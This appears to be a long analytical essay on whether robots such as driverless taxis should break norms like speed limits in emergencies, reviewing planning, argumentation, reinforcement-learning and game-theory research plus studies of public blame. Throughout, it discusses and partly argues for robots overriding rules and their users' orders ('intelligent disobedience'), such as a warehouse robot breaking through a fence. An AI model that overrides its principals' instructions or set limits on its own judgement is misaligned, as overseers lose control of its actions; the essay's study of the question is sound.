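So far the calculation leaves out crashes, which are the main reason for having a speed limit. Let c be the extra probability that speeding kills somebody, inside the taxi or outside it. The condition becomes

(0.045p − c)W > 7.5w

The risk of a crash exists whether or not the passenger is ill, so doubt about the emergency now matters more. The table sets c at one in a thousand, which is probably far too high for a real 10 km drive but makes the pattern easy to see.

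| Chance that the emergency is real | W/w needed, ignoring crashes | W/w needed, with crash risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 167 | 170 |
| 50% | 333 | 349 |
| 10% | 1,667 | 2,143 |
| 2% | 8,333 | No ratio is high enough |

When p is below c/0.045, or about 2.2% here, speeding kills more people than it saves on average. Placing more value on human life doesn't strengthen the case for speeding below that threshold, because it also gives more weight to the risk of a crash. Anyone who adds c should also reconsider w, because if w was already meant to cover the danger to pedestrians, the calculation now counts that danger twice.

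If a robot taxi ranks life strictly above speed limits, the limits have almost no effect on what it does. A robot with a strict ranking, which specialists call a lexicographic ordering, compares its options on the top item and looks at the next one only to break a tie. If crashes are left out, the taxi may speed for any gain in the passenger's chance of survival, however small. Arriving one second sooner lowers the passenger's risk of death by less than two in ten thousand, but that is enough. So is a one-in-a-million chance that the passenger is ill. If crashes are included, the taxi speeds whenever 0.045p is greater than c, and the speed limit affects the decision only if the two are exactly equal.

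The example also shows a problem with penalizing speeding by the minute. At 120 km/h the trip takes 5 minutes, so the taxi saves 7 minutes and is penalized for only 5. The threshold, again ignoring crashes, falls to about 71. A taxi with a ratio of 100 would therefore refuse to drive at 80 km/h but would drive at 120. Including crash risk helps, because going faster is more dangerous, but it would also make sense for the penalty per minute to depend on the speed.

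### Penalty points and an emergency mode

*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) uses graded penalties of this kind. Its rules permit, forbid or require an action under stated conditions, and breaking one adds penalty points. A program translates the rules into answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a solver searches for plans that fit a set of rules and picks the best. In the paper's example, a self-driving car crosses a small town. It gets 2 points for rolling through a stop sign and 3 for entering a no-entry street. Where the speed limit is below 55 mph, it gets 1 point for driving more than 5 but less than 10 mph over the limit, 2 points for 10 to 19 mph over, and 3 points for anything more.

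The penalties repair an older scheme, published by Harders and Inclezan in 2023, that gave a robot three "behaviour modes". In the safe mode it prefers actions that the rules explicitly permit, and in the normal mode it prefers short plans, but it never knowingly breaks a rule in either. In the risky mode, which was meant for emergencies, it ignores the rules and takes the plan with the fewest steps. Tummala and Inclezan point out that this is too crude. A car in risky mode would rank a route that fails to stop for people on a crossing the same as an equally short one that goes up a no-entry street, and would rank finishing at 45 mph the same as finishing at 65.

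Their replacement has two modes. In non-emergency mode the car minimises penalties and uses travel time to break ties, and in emergency mode it does the reverse. On one trip the non-emergency plan took 67 units of time and broke no rules, partly because the car waited for a stopped school bus. The emergency plan took 30 units and incurred 15 penalty points.

The emergency mode ranks time strictly first, so without a further limit the car would incur any number of penalty points to save one unit of time. To prevent this, Tummala and Inclezan give the rules about crossing pedestrians and school buses a very high penalty, such as 50 points, and have the planner reject any plan that incurs it. When every option harms someone, controllers can relax this limit and have the planner minimise such violations instead.

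One of their tests shows how much this limit covers. In emergency mode the car drives at 85 mph where the limit is 25, stops for pedestrians who are crossing, and then drives at 45 where the limit is 15. Tummala and Inclezan present the stop as evidence that their design prevents harm to people even when the stakes are high. That seems right for pedestrians already on the crossing, but the high penalty doesn't apply to the danger to somebody who might step into the road, which is considerable at 85 mph. The ordinary penalties don't discourage that speed either. They stop rising at 20 mph over the limit, and the planner treats every speed above 55 as equally quick, so 65 and 85 get the same score. Better numbers would fix this. Tummala and Inclezan say that in practice experts in ethics and traffic regulation would choose the numbers, but those experts would first have to notice the problem.

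They also sketch a mode that seems to suit the taxi better. The planner gets a maximum travel time and minimises penalties within it. If a doctor wanted the passenger at the hospital within 10 minutes, the taxi would need to average 60 km/h, and going faster would add penalties unnecessarily.

In all these schemes, the robot's controller declares the emergency. Glaze and Inclezan (2025), in *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents*, simulate how a human controller might switch modes partway through a task, with time-sensitive rescues in mind. Their mining robot is supposed to collect gold, silver and iron in that order from a three-by-three grid. The safe plan avoids every risky square and takes 14 steps, while the normal plan crosses medium-risk squares and takes 12. The risky plan takes 7, because the robot can enter any square and collects the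 gold last. When the controller changes the mode, the robot makes a new plan from that point, and its earlier actions remain subject to the mode in force when it took them.

So a person works out that there is an emergency, and the robot works out only which rules to break. The person's decision is much less selective than a standing permission, because the risky mode drops every rule, including those unrelated to the emergency. If nobody is there to turn the mode on, the robot carries on as normal.

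Slow computation may be another difficulty. In the three tests that gave the car a choice of eleven speeds, Tummala and Inclezan's planner took between about 12 and 19 seconds to produce a plan for their tiny town. That delay is tolerable before a drive to hospital but far too long for avoiding a collision.

### Asking what the norm is for

A robot that has only a list of penalties cannot tell when a rule has stopped serving its purpose. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, want robots to reason about the purposes of rules. They borrow an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a rule that keeps vehicles out of a park for the safety of the people in it. Bollards enforce the rule well until someone has a heart attack in the middle of the park, when the rule endangers that person because the ambulance can't get in.

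They call such purposes values, and their method goes roughly as follows:

1. Somebody describes the possible situations and what follows from each combination of actions by everyone involved, since what happens to one driver depends on the others.
2. They label each outcome with the values it promotes or demotes, such as safety.
3. If an action promotes a value, that is an argument for it, and if it demotes a value, that is an argument against it. Arguments for incompatible actions attack each other.
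4. The robot has a ranking of the values. An attack on an argument succeeds only if the attacker's value ranks at least as high as the value behind that argument.
5. The robot does what the surviving arguments support.

Bench-Capon and Modgil call a ranking of values an "audience", because the same argument can persuade one audience and leave another unmoved.

Their main example is the British rule of driving on the left. A stationary obstacle blocks a driver's lane, another car is approaching, and both cars can stop safely. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which makes 25 combinations. If the first driver stays in lane and continues or only slows down, the car hits the obstacle. If the first driver stops, everyone is safe but the car makes no progress. Moving to the right works if the other driver stops, but causes a head-on collision if the other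 driver continues or only slows down. Mounting the pavement may kill pedestrians. A driver who ranks safety above progress will therefore wait behind the obstacle. If no car is coming, changing lane allows progress without reducing safety, so it is better than either obeying the rule or breaking it by driving on the pavement.

This account explains well why drivers go round parked cars. It works there because an empty road leaves nothing to trade off. The taxi's case has the same problem as Asimov's first law, because safety counts both for and against speeding. The two arguments appeal to the same value, and each defeats the other. The method guarantees a single answer only if no arguments from the same value attack each other in a circle, and these two do.

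One could instead treat the passenger's life and the pedestrians' lives as separate values and rank the passenger's higher. But Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *When and How to Violate Norms*, say that if life is the preferred value, it should not matter whose life is at stake. That seems correct, and it means that the ranking cannot settle the question. The difference is that the passenger faces a large chance of dying and each pedestrian a tiny one. To account for chance when an outcome depends on what other people do, Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest arguing about how those people are likely to behave or calculating an expected value. Calculating an expected value for the taxi again requires p and c.

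Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest deriving the ranking of values from the law, because judges' decisions often reveal which values they put first, and some existing software searches for the ranking that best explains a set of cases. They also suggest using fables and parables, which were written to recommend particular choices. Several rankings may fit the evidence equally well, and they think some diversity among robots could be useful. Diversity is less attractive for driverless taxis, since a pedestrian can't know which ranking an approaching car uses.

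### Three tests from the law

In *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (2023), Amika Singh of Harvard Law School and Munindar Singh of North Carolina State University start from how courts treat people who break rules. They propose judging a deviation by three tests adapted from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In their example, a self-driving car crosses to the wrong side of the road and explains that it was avoiding a collision. The objective test is whether a collision really was imminent. The subjective test is whether the car believed that one was, even if the belief was false. The practical test is whether the manoeuvre was sensible in the circumstances, since in heavy traffic the car may have risked several head-on collisions to avoid a minor bump. In principle, a deviation should pass all three tests.

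They then write the robot's reasoning as an argument:

1. The robot ought to protect its client's interest.
2. One way to do so is to deviate from a certain norm.
3. So the robot should deviate from the norm.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, and Singh and Singh don't claim it does. The three tests serve as critical questions, and a bad answer to any of them defeats the argument. For the taxi, the questions are whether the passenger is really in danger, whether the taxi has assessed that they are, and whether speeding on these streets is reasonable.

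Courts have accepted some deviations of this kind. In *Ploof v. Putnam*, a Vermont case from 1910, a family caught in a storm tied their boat to a stranger's dock, and the owner's employee untied it. The court held that necessity justified using the dock. Singh and Singh treat this as a case about the objective test, because nobody doubted there was a storm. They also borrow the idea from American negligence law that people are liable only for harm they could foresee. If nobody could have predicted that keeping to a norm would lead to harm, there was no duty to break it. So a taxi that kept to 50 with a passenger who seemed only tired would not be at fault if the passenger turned out to be dying.

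They found no case about speeding to hospital that fits their scheme, and suggest this is because officials usually let such drivers off. They think the authorities can overlook the speeding if nobody gets hurt, but would probably not accept it if somebody does. This may well describe how human drivers are treated, but it is little use to a taxi that has to decide beforehand, when it can only estimate the risk of hurting someone.

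The objective test has a similar problem. During the trip the taxi has only its own estimate of the passenger's condition, so it would apply the objective and subjective tests in the same way. The tests therefore seem better suited to somebody reviewing the decision than to the robot making it, although Singh and Singh intend them for both. The practical test also requires comparing the passenger's risk with everyone else's, and they don't explain how to do this. For difficult cases they suggest asking a human, or training software on past interactions with users to answer the critical questions.

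### Learning which norm to break

The planning programs from Kasenberg and Scheutz and from Inclezan's group need a model of how the world responds to the robot's actions, but reinforcement learning can work without one. The robot, or a simulation of it, tries different actions, receives rewards and punishments, and gradually learns the policy with the highest total reward. A taxi rewarded only for quick trips will learn to speed all the time, so its designers have to build the norms into the rewards.

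One technique for this is the restraining bolt, named after the device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. It originally gave the robot a bonus for satisfying a formula in temporal logic. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) explains why this works badly for conditional norms. "If there are pedestrians at the crossing, stop" is satisfied whenever there are no pedestrians, so a car could collect bonuses by lingering on empty streets. A later version, the normative restraining bolt, punishes violations instead, but its designers had to find the right punishments by trial and error.

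In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan replace the guesswork with an algorithm. In multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), a robot has several goals and learns about each separately. Here, each norm is one of those goals. The robot learns to predict how many violations of each norm will follow from an action, with later violations counting for less. It then weights the prediction for each norm and combines these with its prediction of how well the action serves its task.

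They define a maximally compliant policy as one that does as well on every norm as any policy could. They prove that such a policy minimizes the expected discounted number of violations of each norm, which follows almost directly from the definition, and that one exists if, in every state, at least one action is the best available for all the norms at once.

This condition is likely to fail in an emergency. With a sick passenger on board, staying at 50 best complies with the speed limit, but going faster best complies with the operator's instruction to reach the hospital quickly. No action is best for both, so no maximally compliant policy exists. The guarantee therefore applies to ordinary trips but not to emergencies like this one.

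People have to rank the norms in case they conflict. The algorithm then computes punishments large enough to enforce the ranking. According to AIhub, a robot that learns optimal behaviour will then violate the norms as little as possible, with the highest-ranked norms taking priority. This guarantee is useful, but it covers only whether the robot follows the ranking, not whether the ranking is good.

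AIhub's example comes from a simulated grid where a robot gathers resources. One norm tells it to keep out of dangerous areas, and a higher-ranked norm tells it to reach a market by a deadline. The robot is stuck unless it crosses a dangerous area, so it crosses one. Later it could gather more resources by crossing another, but it takes the safe path. One would want the taxi to behave the same way, speeding no more than it has to and never for profit. However, the robot fully satisfies the market norm once it arrives on time, and then the lower norm matters again. A norm to keep the passenger's risk of death as low as possible is never fully satisfied in this way, because the taxi could always save another second by speeding more.

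Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) have since acknowledged this problem with strict rankings in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*. They note that some risk of violating the top norm is often unavoidable, and that under a strict ranking the robot will give up every lower norm, and its task, to avoid even a slight increase in that risk. They propose a "fuzzy" priority instead. The higher norm usually takes priority, but a large improvement on a lower norm can justify a marginally worse result on the higher one.

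They test this in the game *Pac-Man*, using neural networks because the game has far too many situations for the earlier method. The algorithm that computed the punishments does not work at this scale, so they try many sets of punishments and choose among the resulting policies by a measure the user defines. A taxi trained this way could keep to 50 when speeding would save only a second, but speed when it would save several minutes. The user would have to decide how much extra risk to the passenger counts as marginal, which is much the same decision as choosing W/w.

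## What is the case for letting robots break norms in emergencies?

The case for letting robots break norms in emergencies is that a robot that never knowingly broke one would sometimes let a person die to follow a rule, even though the people who made the rule would gladly have seen it broken. Only permission to break norms reliably prevents such deaths. People alarmed by robots that weigh and rank norms may still prefer one that never knowingly breaks them, because it would be simpler to build and easier to predict.

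### Why better rules may not be enough

Rules with more exceptions would still miss some emergencies, because people write rules in advance and small details can change whether an action is harmful. An article in The Conversation about robots that reject commands gives the example of throwing a ball out of a window. The ball may land harmlessly in a yard, or it may make a driver swerve and crash. Throwing a ball to a child is usually fine, unless the child means to duck and let it fly through an open window. Similarly, a council could add an exception to a speed limit for sick passengers, but that exception would not cover a taxi speeding to escape a wildfire.

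The council could instead write one broad exception, allowing taxis to speed when necessary to prevent serious harm. That would cover the wildfire, but the taxi would have to judge what is necessary and which harms are serious. It would make almost the same judgement if it overrode the limit without an exception, so anyone who wouldn't trust a robot to override the limit shouldn't trust it to apply the exception either.

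Following a norm can also defeat its purpose, as when the bollards that protect people in a park keep out an ambulance. Suppose a care robot must stay out of the kitchen so that nobody trips over it, and its owner collapses there while a pan is burning on the stove. Nobody is walking around in the kitchen, so staying out protects no one. The case for breaking this norm is about as strong as it could be, because nothing weighs against saving the owner's life. The case for letting the taxi speed is weaker, because speeding still endangers pedestrians.

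Robots may also notice dangers that people miss. One reason to make robots follow human rules is that people usually understand the situation better, but this reason is weaker when the robot has better information.

Finally, a robot that keeps to the rules can still do harm. Scheutz and Malle describe a self-driving car whose only options are to hit a pedestrian, endanger its own driver or risk a crash with oncoming traffic. Many people think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and designers could reasonably give extra weight to any crash the taxi would cause. The taxi would then need a stronger reason to speed, but speeding could still be justified. Ruling it out altogether would mean holding that saving a passenger's life could never justify even a tiny added risk to pedestrians, and people impose such risks every day just to get to work.

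### What guide dogs do

Researchers who want robots to disobey often start from guide dogs. *Seeing Eye Dogs*, by the American guide-dog school The Seeing Eye, explains how a dog and handler cross a street. The handler listens to the traffic and says "forward" when it is moving parallel to the crossing. If a car is running the light or turning into the crossing, the dog ignores the command until it is safe to go. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience. *See Spot Guide* (2024), a study of a four-legged guide robot, says it happens when the dog understands something about the surroundings that the handler doesn't, such as a speeding car or a sudden drop.

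The dogs can make mistakes. *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023), a lecture from another school, Pilot Dogs, says the handler must decide when it is safe to enter the street, and warns that it is unreasonable to expect a dog to assess traffic flow accurately. Handlers also have to maintain the dog's skill. The school tells them to practise by waiting until a car is about to pull in front of them, saying "forward", and praising the dog for disobeying. Too much practice can make a dog hesitate at kerbs, while a handler who habitually steps out as he gives the command teaches the dog that he wants instant obedience.

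Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, proposed building a robot that could do the same job. They divide intelligent disobedience into five steps, which would go like this at a crossing:

1. Global objectives: the robot has standing aims, such as keeping its handler safe.
2. Local objectives: it works out what the handler wants now, perhaps to reach a shop across the road.
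3. Plan recognition: it works out how the handler means to get there, since there may be several crossings nearby.
4. Consistency check: it compares this plan with its objectives and finds that stepping out would endanger the handler.
5. Mediation: it decides what to do about the conflict, which could mean waiting or leading the handler to a different crossing.

The robot should persist even if the handler says "hop up", the usual command for urging on a stalled dog. Mirsky and Stone do not count a wheelchair that automatically stops before hitting a wall as intelligently disobedient, because it does not reason about its user's goals. They also want the robot to ask questions or explain the problem before disobeying, if that might resolve the conflict. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) proposes using the same framework for a robot in an elderly care home.

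These steps fit the taxi less well because it has no disagreement with its user to mediate. The passenger wants to reach the hospital quickly, and anyone who cares about the passenger's safety would want the same for them. The conflict is with a rule that protects other people. Mirsky and Stone include the safety of passers-by and respect for social norms among the robot's global objectives, so two global objectives conflict, and the five steps include no method for choosing between them.

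### From the kerb to the warehouse

Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) extends the idea to a scale of autonomy adapted from the levels used for self-driving cars. At each higher level, a machine has more freedom and a different way to disobey.

| Level | How much the machine decides | Example of disobedience | What kind of act it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A factory arm stops because of a faulty motor | Only looks like disobedience |
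| 1 | Supports what the user does | A grammar checker corrects a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction | Overrules the user's choice |
| 2 | Well-defined parts of a task | A robot vacuum refuses to go on cleaning because a small animal is in its path | Refusal |
| 3 | Everything in some conditions | A surgical robot pauses a human operator's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding | Takes control from the user |
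| 4 | Everything, within set constraints | A warehouse robot breaks through the fence to carry explosives away from a fire | Breaks a standing norm |
| 5 | Everything | A digital farm manager switches the farm to a different kind of plant | Departs from its mission |

The last column, which is not part of Mirsky's scale, shows how much the meaning of "disobedience" changes across the levels. Mirsky puts the guide dog at level 2 when it won't step off the kerb and at level 3 when it pulls its handler away from an obstacle. The taxi that speeds for a passenger in a medical crisis is at level 4, with the warehouse robot.

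The guide dog is good evidence that an assistant should not always obey. Blind people trust their lives to animals that sometimes ignore their commands, and they are safer for it. The guide dog is much weaker evidence about the warehouse robot. When a dog refuses to cross, it usually leaves its handler standing on the pavement, where the handler is allowed to be and is probably safe. If the dog is wrong, the handler loses a few seconds. When the warehouse robot leaves its permitted area, it takes explosives past a fence that people outside may be relying on. If it has mistaken steam for smoke, it has created a danger to people who are not its users.

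Pilot Dogs notes that a guide dog may suddenly stop or step back in the middle of a crossing, and Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience?* (2025) describes one that finds a safe detour when construction blocks the pavement. But neither dog goes anywhere that a rule forbids. A closer parallel to the warehouse robot would be a dog that drags its handler into the road against the lights to escape falling scaffolding. That dog might well be right, but it would need a different skill from stopping a handler from stepping off the kerb.

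The article in The Conversation has the same gap. It describes a robot with a rule that lets it refuse an action that might cause harm, and concludes that "robots must be able to disobey in order to obey". But it also says that robots should never perform illegal actions, so its argument for disobedience doesn't extend to letting the taxi exceed 50.

Mirsky wrote in 2025 that disobedience at level 4 and above was rare because it needed extended deliberation that was beyond current technology. The planning programs that break speed limits in simulation don't contradict this, since a person has to tell them there is an emergency. Mirsky also suggests limiting the research at first, partly because people could use a robot's ability to disobey to get around its safeguards. Under these limits, researchers would start with settings where the robot and its users share the same goals, define clearly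 where it may act on its own, and have people design its decision thresholds. Some boundaries would be absolute. For example, Mirsky thinks a robot moving among people should always avoid collisions. If the fence is breakable and the ban on collisions isn't, people have to sort the robot's norms into two groups beforehand, which comes close to giving the robot standing permission to break the norms in one of them.

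### When a robot should second-guess its orders

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, give a mathematical argument for disobedience. In their model, a person repeatedly gives orders to a robot, which can follow each order or do something else. They want the same outcomes, but only the person knows what makes an outcome good. The reward for taking action a in situation s is

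R(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a)

Here φ lists the features of the action, which for a taxi might include travel time and comfort. θ lists how much the person cares about each feature. The robot tries to infer θ from the person's orders. The person makes mistakes, but chooses good options more often than bad ones.

The authors define the robot's autonomy advantage as the extra reward that it can expect from acting on its own judgement instead of following the order:

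Δ = E[R(s, robot's action) − R(s, order)]

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that uses its average estimate of θ, given all the orders so far, never has a negative advantage, and has a positive one in some rounds unless the person always gives the best possible order. Obeying is always one of the robot's options, so if it picks the option with the highest expected reward, that reward is at least as high as the expected reward from obeying. For example, if a passenger has ordered the quickest route on fifty trips and then selects a long detour by mistake, an obedient taxi takes the detour, but a taxi that uses its estimate of θ probably doesn't.

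The proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is right, and the authors think a real robot's model will almost certainly be wrong in some way. In their simulations, the worst mistake is leaving out a feature that the person cares about. The robot then disobeys more than it should, and can do worse than a robot that simply obeys. Suppose a taxi can drive at 40, 50 or 60 km/h and fines start at 51, but its model leaves out fines and includes only features that rise or fall steadily with speed. Whatever weights it infers for those features, either 40 or 60 will look at least as good as 50, so an order to drive at 50 will always look like a mistake or a choice that makes no difference.

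Extra features that the person doesn't care about do much less damage. They make the robot more obedient than it needs to be, but it still does better than one that always obeys. The paper also proposes a safeguard in which the robot obeys all of its first ten orders and checks whether its model could explain each one separately. If it often could not, the model probably lacks a feature, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this helped the robots with missing features and did not hurt the others. The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

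All of this concerns orders from a user, and the reward is whatever the user wants. If a passenger always wants to go faster, a taxi that learns this has a reason to speed even if nobody is ill. One could apply the result to the speed limit by treating the council as the person giving the order. The theorem then becomes a mathematical version of the argument from purposes. If councils sometimes write imperfect limits, and the taxi correctly understands what the council wants, it can do better than by following the limit to the letter. The second condition is hard to meet because a council sets one limit for a street and may leave it there for decades, so the taxi has few orders to learn from. Emergencies are also rare and unusual, so a missing feature is likely to matter in them.

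### A game in which waiting is free

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) uses game theory to analyse the guide dog's situation. A leader, based on the handler, proposes an action, and a follower, based on the dog, obeys or disobeys. Some actions reach the leader's goal, some harm the leader and others are neutral. The leader can recognise the actions that reach the goal but can't tell harmful actions from neutral ones, while the follower can tell all three kinds apart. If the follower disobeys, nothing changes and the leader proposes another action.

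The leader gets 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for being harmed, and either event ends the game. The follower gets 1 point for disobeying a harmful proposal and loses 1 for disobeying a harmless one. The main result is that the players will reach the goal in a finite number of steps if a safe route exists and both play as well as possible. The follower blocks only the harmful proposals. It doesn't need a reward for reaching the goal, which should make such an assistant easier to design.

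If there is no safe route to the goal, the players are in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap. No available action reaches the goal, and every harmless action leads to another such situation. The follower can keep blocking harmful proposals forever, earning a point each time, so no one is harmed but the players never reach the goal.

This is a good outcome if the alternative is walking under a bus. But in an emergency, delay is part of the harm. A taxi that stays safely where it is with a heart attack patient on board doesn't protect the patient, and the game can't represent this because its world stays still while the players wait. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real surroundings change and that a real follower would make mistakes, including obeying harmful proposals. They also mention that one could extend the game to let the follower choose an alternative action. For now, the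 follower can only refuse, so the result supports the dog's refusal at the kerb but doesn't apply to the robot that breaks through a fence.

### Do people want robots to act?

Psychologists have studied a related question using the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it and kills one person instead. Diverting it saves more lives but breaks perhaps the most serious norm, the one against killing. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues made what they describe as the first comparison of people's moral judgements about humans and robots in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015). In two online experiments with a total of 316 participants, people expected robots more strongly than humans to sacrifice one person to save several.

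*Which robot am I thinking about?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2016) found a similar pattern in three more studies. People blamed a robot more for letting four people die than for sacrificing one to save them, and blamed a human more for the sacrifice. Participants seem to have pictured a mechanical-looking robot. Because the early participants were all American, *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz) compared American and Japanese participants in two experiments, and reported that the two groups' blame judgements for robots were parallel. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) also describes more than 80 randomised experiments, from which the researchers concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by their intentions.

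Other results suggest that people don't always want robots to save as many lives as possible. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, on rescues in which doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot more favourably for saving one innocent victim of an accident than for saving two people who had caused it. The same pattern appeared in a web survey of about 19,000 people.

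People sometimes blame humans and robots differently even when they think both should do the same thing. In *AI in the Sky*, which concerns a military missile strike, more than 80% of the participants in the comparison said that the agent should launch the missile. They applied the same standard to a human drone pilot and two artificial agents, but blamed the human and the machines differently. The suggested explanation is that people see a pilot more readily than a machine as part of a social structure that can justify the decision.

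Across six of the nine studies in Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, people disliked the idea of machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. This is compatible with the trolley results, because someone can think that a robot already standing beside the lever ought to pull it and also wish that nobody had put a robot there.

Judgements about stories do not show what people would accept from a real machine. In the trolley story, everyone knows that diverting the trolley will save people who would otherwise die. The taxi might have a 10% chance of being right about its passenger, and the people judging it might live on the street where it is doing 80. The experiments do undermine one defence of strict rule-keeping, that the public will excuse a robot for any harm it merely failed to prevent, because some people did not excuse the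 robot in the stories.

### What if the norm itself is bad?

Some critics of norm-following robots add that human norms often don't deserve to be followed. A norm can be biased, for example if a reception robot asks every visitor to uncover their face, which excludes some Muslim women. A norm can also go out of date. When COVID-19 arrived, people in many countries stopped shaking hands within weeks, but a robot that had learned the old custom would have kept offering its hand. Even a norm that everybody seems to support may survive only because each person wrongly believes that the others like it.

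These are good reasons to doubt that following norms makes a robot ethical, but they support changing bad norms more clearly than breaking them in emergencies. A biased reception rule is just as unfair outside an emergency, when people have plenty of time to rewrite it. If a robot breaks the rule for one visitor in a crisis, the next visitor still faces it. A robot also often can't tell whether a few people who ignore a norm are behaving badly or are the first to abandon it, and this may take years to become clear.

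A bad norm can still cause an emergency, or make one worse. If an outdated rule keeps a care robot away from a choking patient, the robot has a strong reason to break the rule. But the reason is that the patient is choking, so it would be nearly as strong if the rule were new and sensible.

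## Why is the ability to override norms risky?

A robot that can break a rule in an emergency can also break it when there is no emergency. For example, a taxi that can exceed 50 km/h for a dying passenger could also do so if it mistakes a sleeping passenger for a dying one. A hard speed cap protects pedestrians however badly the taxi misjudges its passengers, but if the taxi can override the cap, that protection is only as reliable as its judgement.

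This argument applies even if the robot is well made and not malicious. A taxi with excellent judgement would still provide excellent protection, but that protection would be much harder to check. An inspector can test a speed cap in an afternoon by trying to make the car go faster on a track. To test a limit that the taxi may override, the inspector has to know how the taxi will classify every sort of passenger it might carry, including those who are drunk or lying.

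An override can also remove only part of a norm's protection. If the taxi may exceed the limit of 50 but has a hard cap of 65, a mistake about a passenger cannot make it drive at 120.

Human drivers have the same ability, since almost any car can exceed 50, and cities tolerate this. So the ability alone can't be a decisive objection. Much depends on how often the robot would use it wrongly, which can be surprisingly often when real emergencies are rare.

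### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a fleet of taxis makes a million trips, and in 100 of them the passenger has a real emergency in which speeding would help. The taxis have a detector that catches 95% of these emergencies and wrongly reports one on 0.5% of the other trips. They speed whenever it reports an emergency. All these numbers are invented. The results are

justified overrides: 0.95 × 100 = 95

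unjustified overrides: 0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000

Only about 2% of the overrides are justified, even though the detector classifies 99.5% of all trips correctly. Catching more emergencies would barely change this, because a detector that caught all 100 would still produce 5,000 false alarms. Reducing the error rate on ordinary trips would help far more, but engineers would have to cut it by a factor of 500, to 0.001% or one trip in 100,000, to raise the justified share to 90%. There would then be about 10 unjustified overrides and 95 justified ones.

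If 500 passengers also pretend to be ill and the taxis believe them, the justified share falls back to 95 out of 605, or about 16%.

The share doesn't settle whether the overrides are worth having, because a justified override may do much more good than an unjustified one does harm. Let B be the average net benefit of a justified override, H the average harm of an unjustified one, and U the number of unjustified overrides. Allowing overrides does more good than harm when

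95B > UH, or B/H > U/95

| Detector | Justified | Unjustified | Share justified | B must be more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs on 0.5% of ordinary trips | 95 | 5,000 | 2% | 53 times H |
| Errs on 0.001% | 95 | 10 | 90% | 0.11 times H |
| Errs on 0.001%, plus 500 believed fakes | 95 | 510 | 16% | 5.4 times H |

In the earlier example of the 10 km drive to hospital, speeding lowered a sick passenger's risk of death by 0.045 and raised the chance of a fatal crash by 0.001. B is then 0.044 of a life and H is 0.001, so B/H is 44. With the first detector, overriding the speed limit saves about 4.2 lives in a million trips but causes 5 deaths, so the fleet would do better to obey the limit. With the second detector and the 500 fakes, overriding saves 4.2 lives and causes about 0.5 deaths. It is clearly worthwhile in that case, even though five out of six overrides are mistakes.

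With a more realistic crash risk of one in ten thousand, however, B/H would be about 449, and speeding would save more lives than it took even with the first detector. So false alarms don't rule out letting taxis speed, but someone has to know the numbers before allowing it. The risk from the 5,000 unnecessary high-speed drives also falls mostly on people who don't benefit from the 95 useful ones.

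Outsiders don't yet have the real numbers because robotaxi companies don't publish statistics on sleeping customers or on emergencies during rides, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. San Francisco didn't disclose its figures either, although officials in Austin said that San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025. The Los Angeles Times describes a typical false alarm in which a man fell asleep on a six-minute ride home, a remote assistant failed to wake him through the speakers, and firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the trip had ended. A taxi that treated every unresponsive passenger as an emergency would have raced him to hospital.

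### Can the models recognise danger?

Many new robots use vision-language models, which take in images and text and respond in words. *Better Safe Than Sorry?* (Choi, Lee and Song, 2025) tested how well 17 of these models recognise emergencies. It used 100 pairs of similar generated images, one showing an emergency and the other a harmless scene, such as someone giving CPR to a person and someone practising it on a mannequin. The models recognised between 70% and 100% of the emergencies, but they also called between 31% and 96% of the harmless scenes dangerous. All 17 models got the same seven harmless scenes wrong.

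GPT-4o, for example, caught 98 of the 100 emergencies, but its reported precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) implies that it also raised about 54 false alarms on the 100 harmless scenes. The paper's text gives a false-alarm rate of 38%, which doesn't match its table. Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested four of the models on 25 pairs of real photographs.

These rates don't apply to ordinary taxi rides, because the researchers chose harmless scenes that look like emergencies, and most passengers just look at their phones. But the rates suggest that a taxi's false alarms would come from such look-alikes. If one trip in 60 included a look-alike, such as a passenger slumped in sleep, a detector that got 31% of look-alikes wrong would raise a false alarm on about 0.5% of all trips. With the same detector, the rate would fall to 0.001% only if look-alikes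 occurred on one trip in 31,000, and sleeping passengers are almost certainly more common than that.

One way to reduce false alarms is to make the detector more cautious. Choi and colleagues told four models to answer "dangerous" only if there was a clear and immediate risk that required action. False alarms fell in all four, but the models also missed more real emergencies. More careful wording therefore leads to fewer errors affecting people who are safe and more affecting people who are in danger.

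Models may raise false alarms partly because they rely on which things usually appear together. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) gives this explanation for false alarms about workers being struck on construction sites. Such a model might report a hazard because a picture contains a worker and a digger, even if they are far apart. A taxi with the same weakness could mistake a nurse slumped in his seat on the way to a hospital night shift for a dying passenger.

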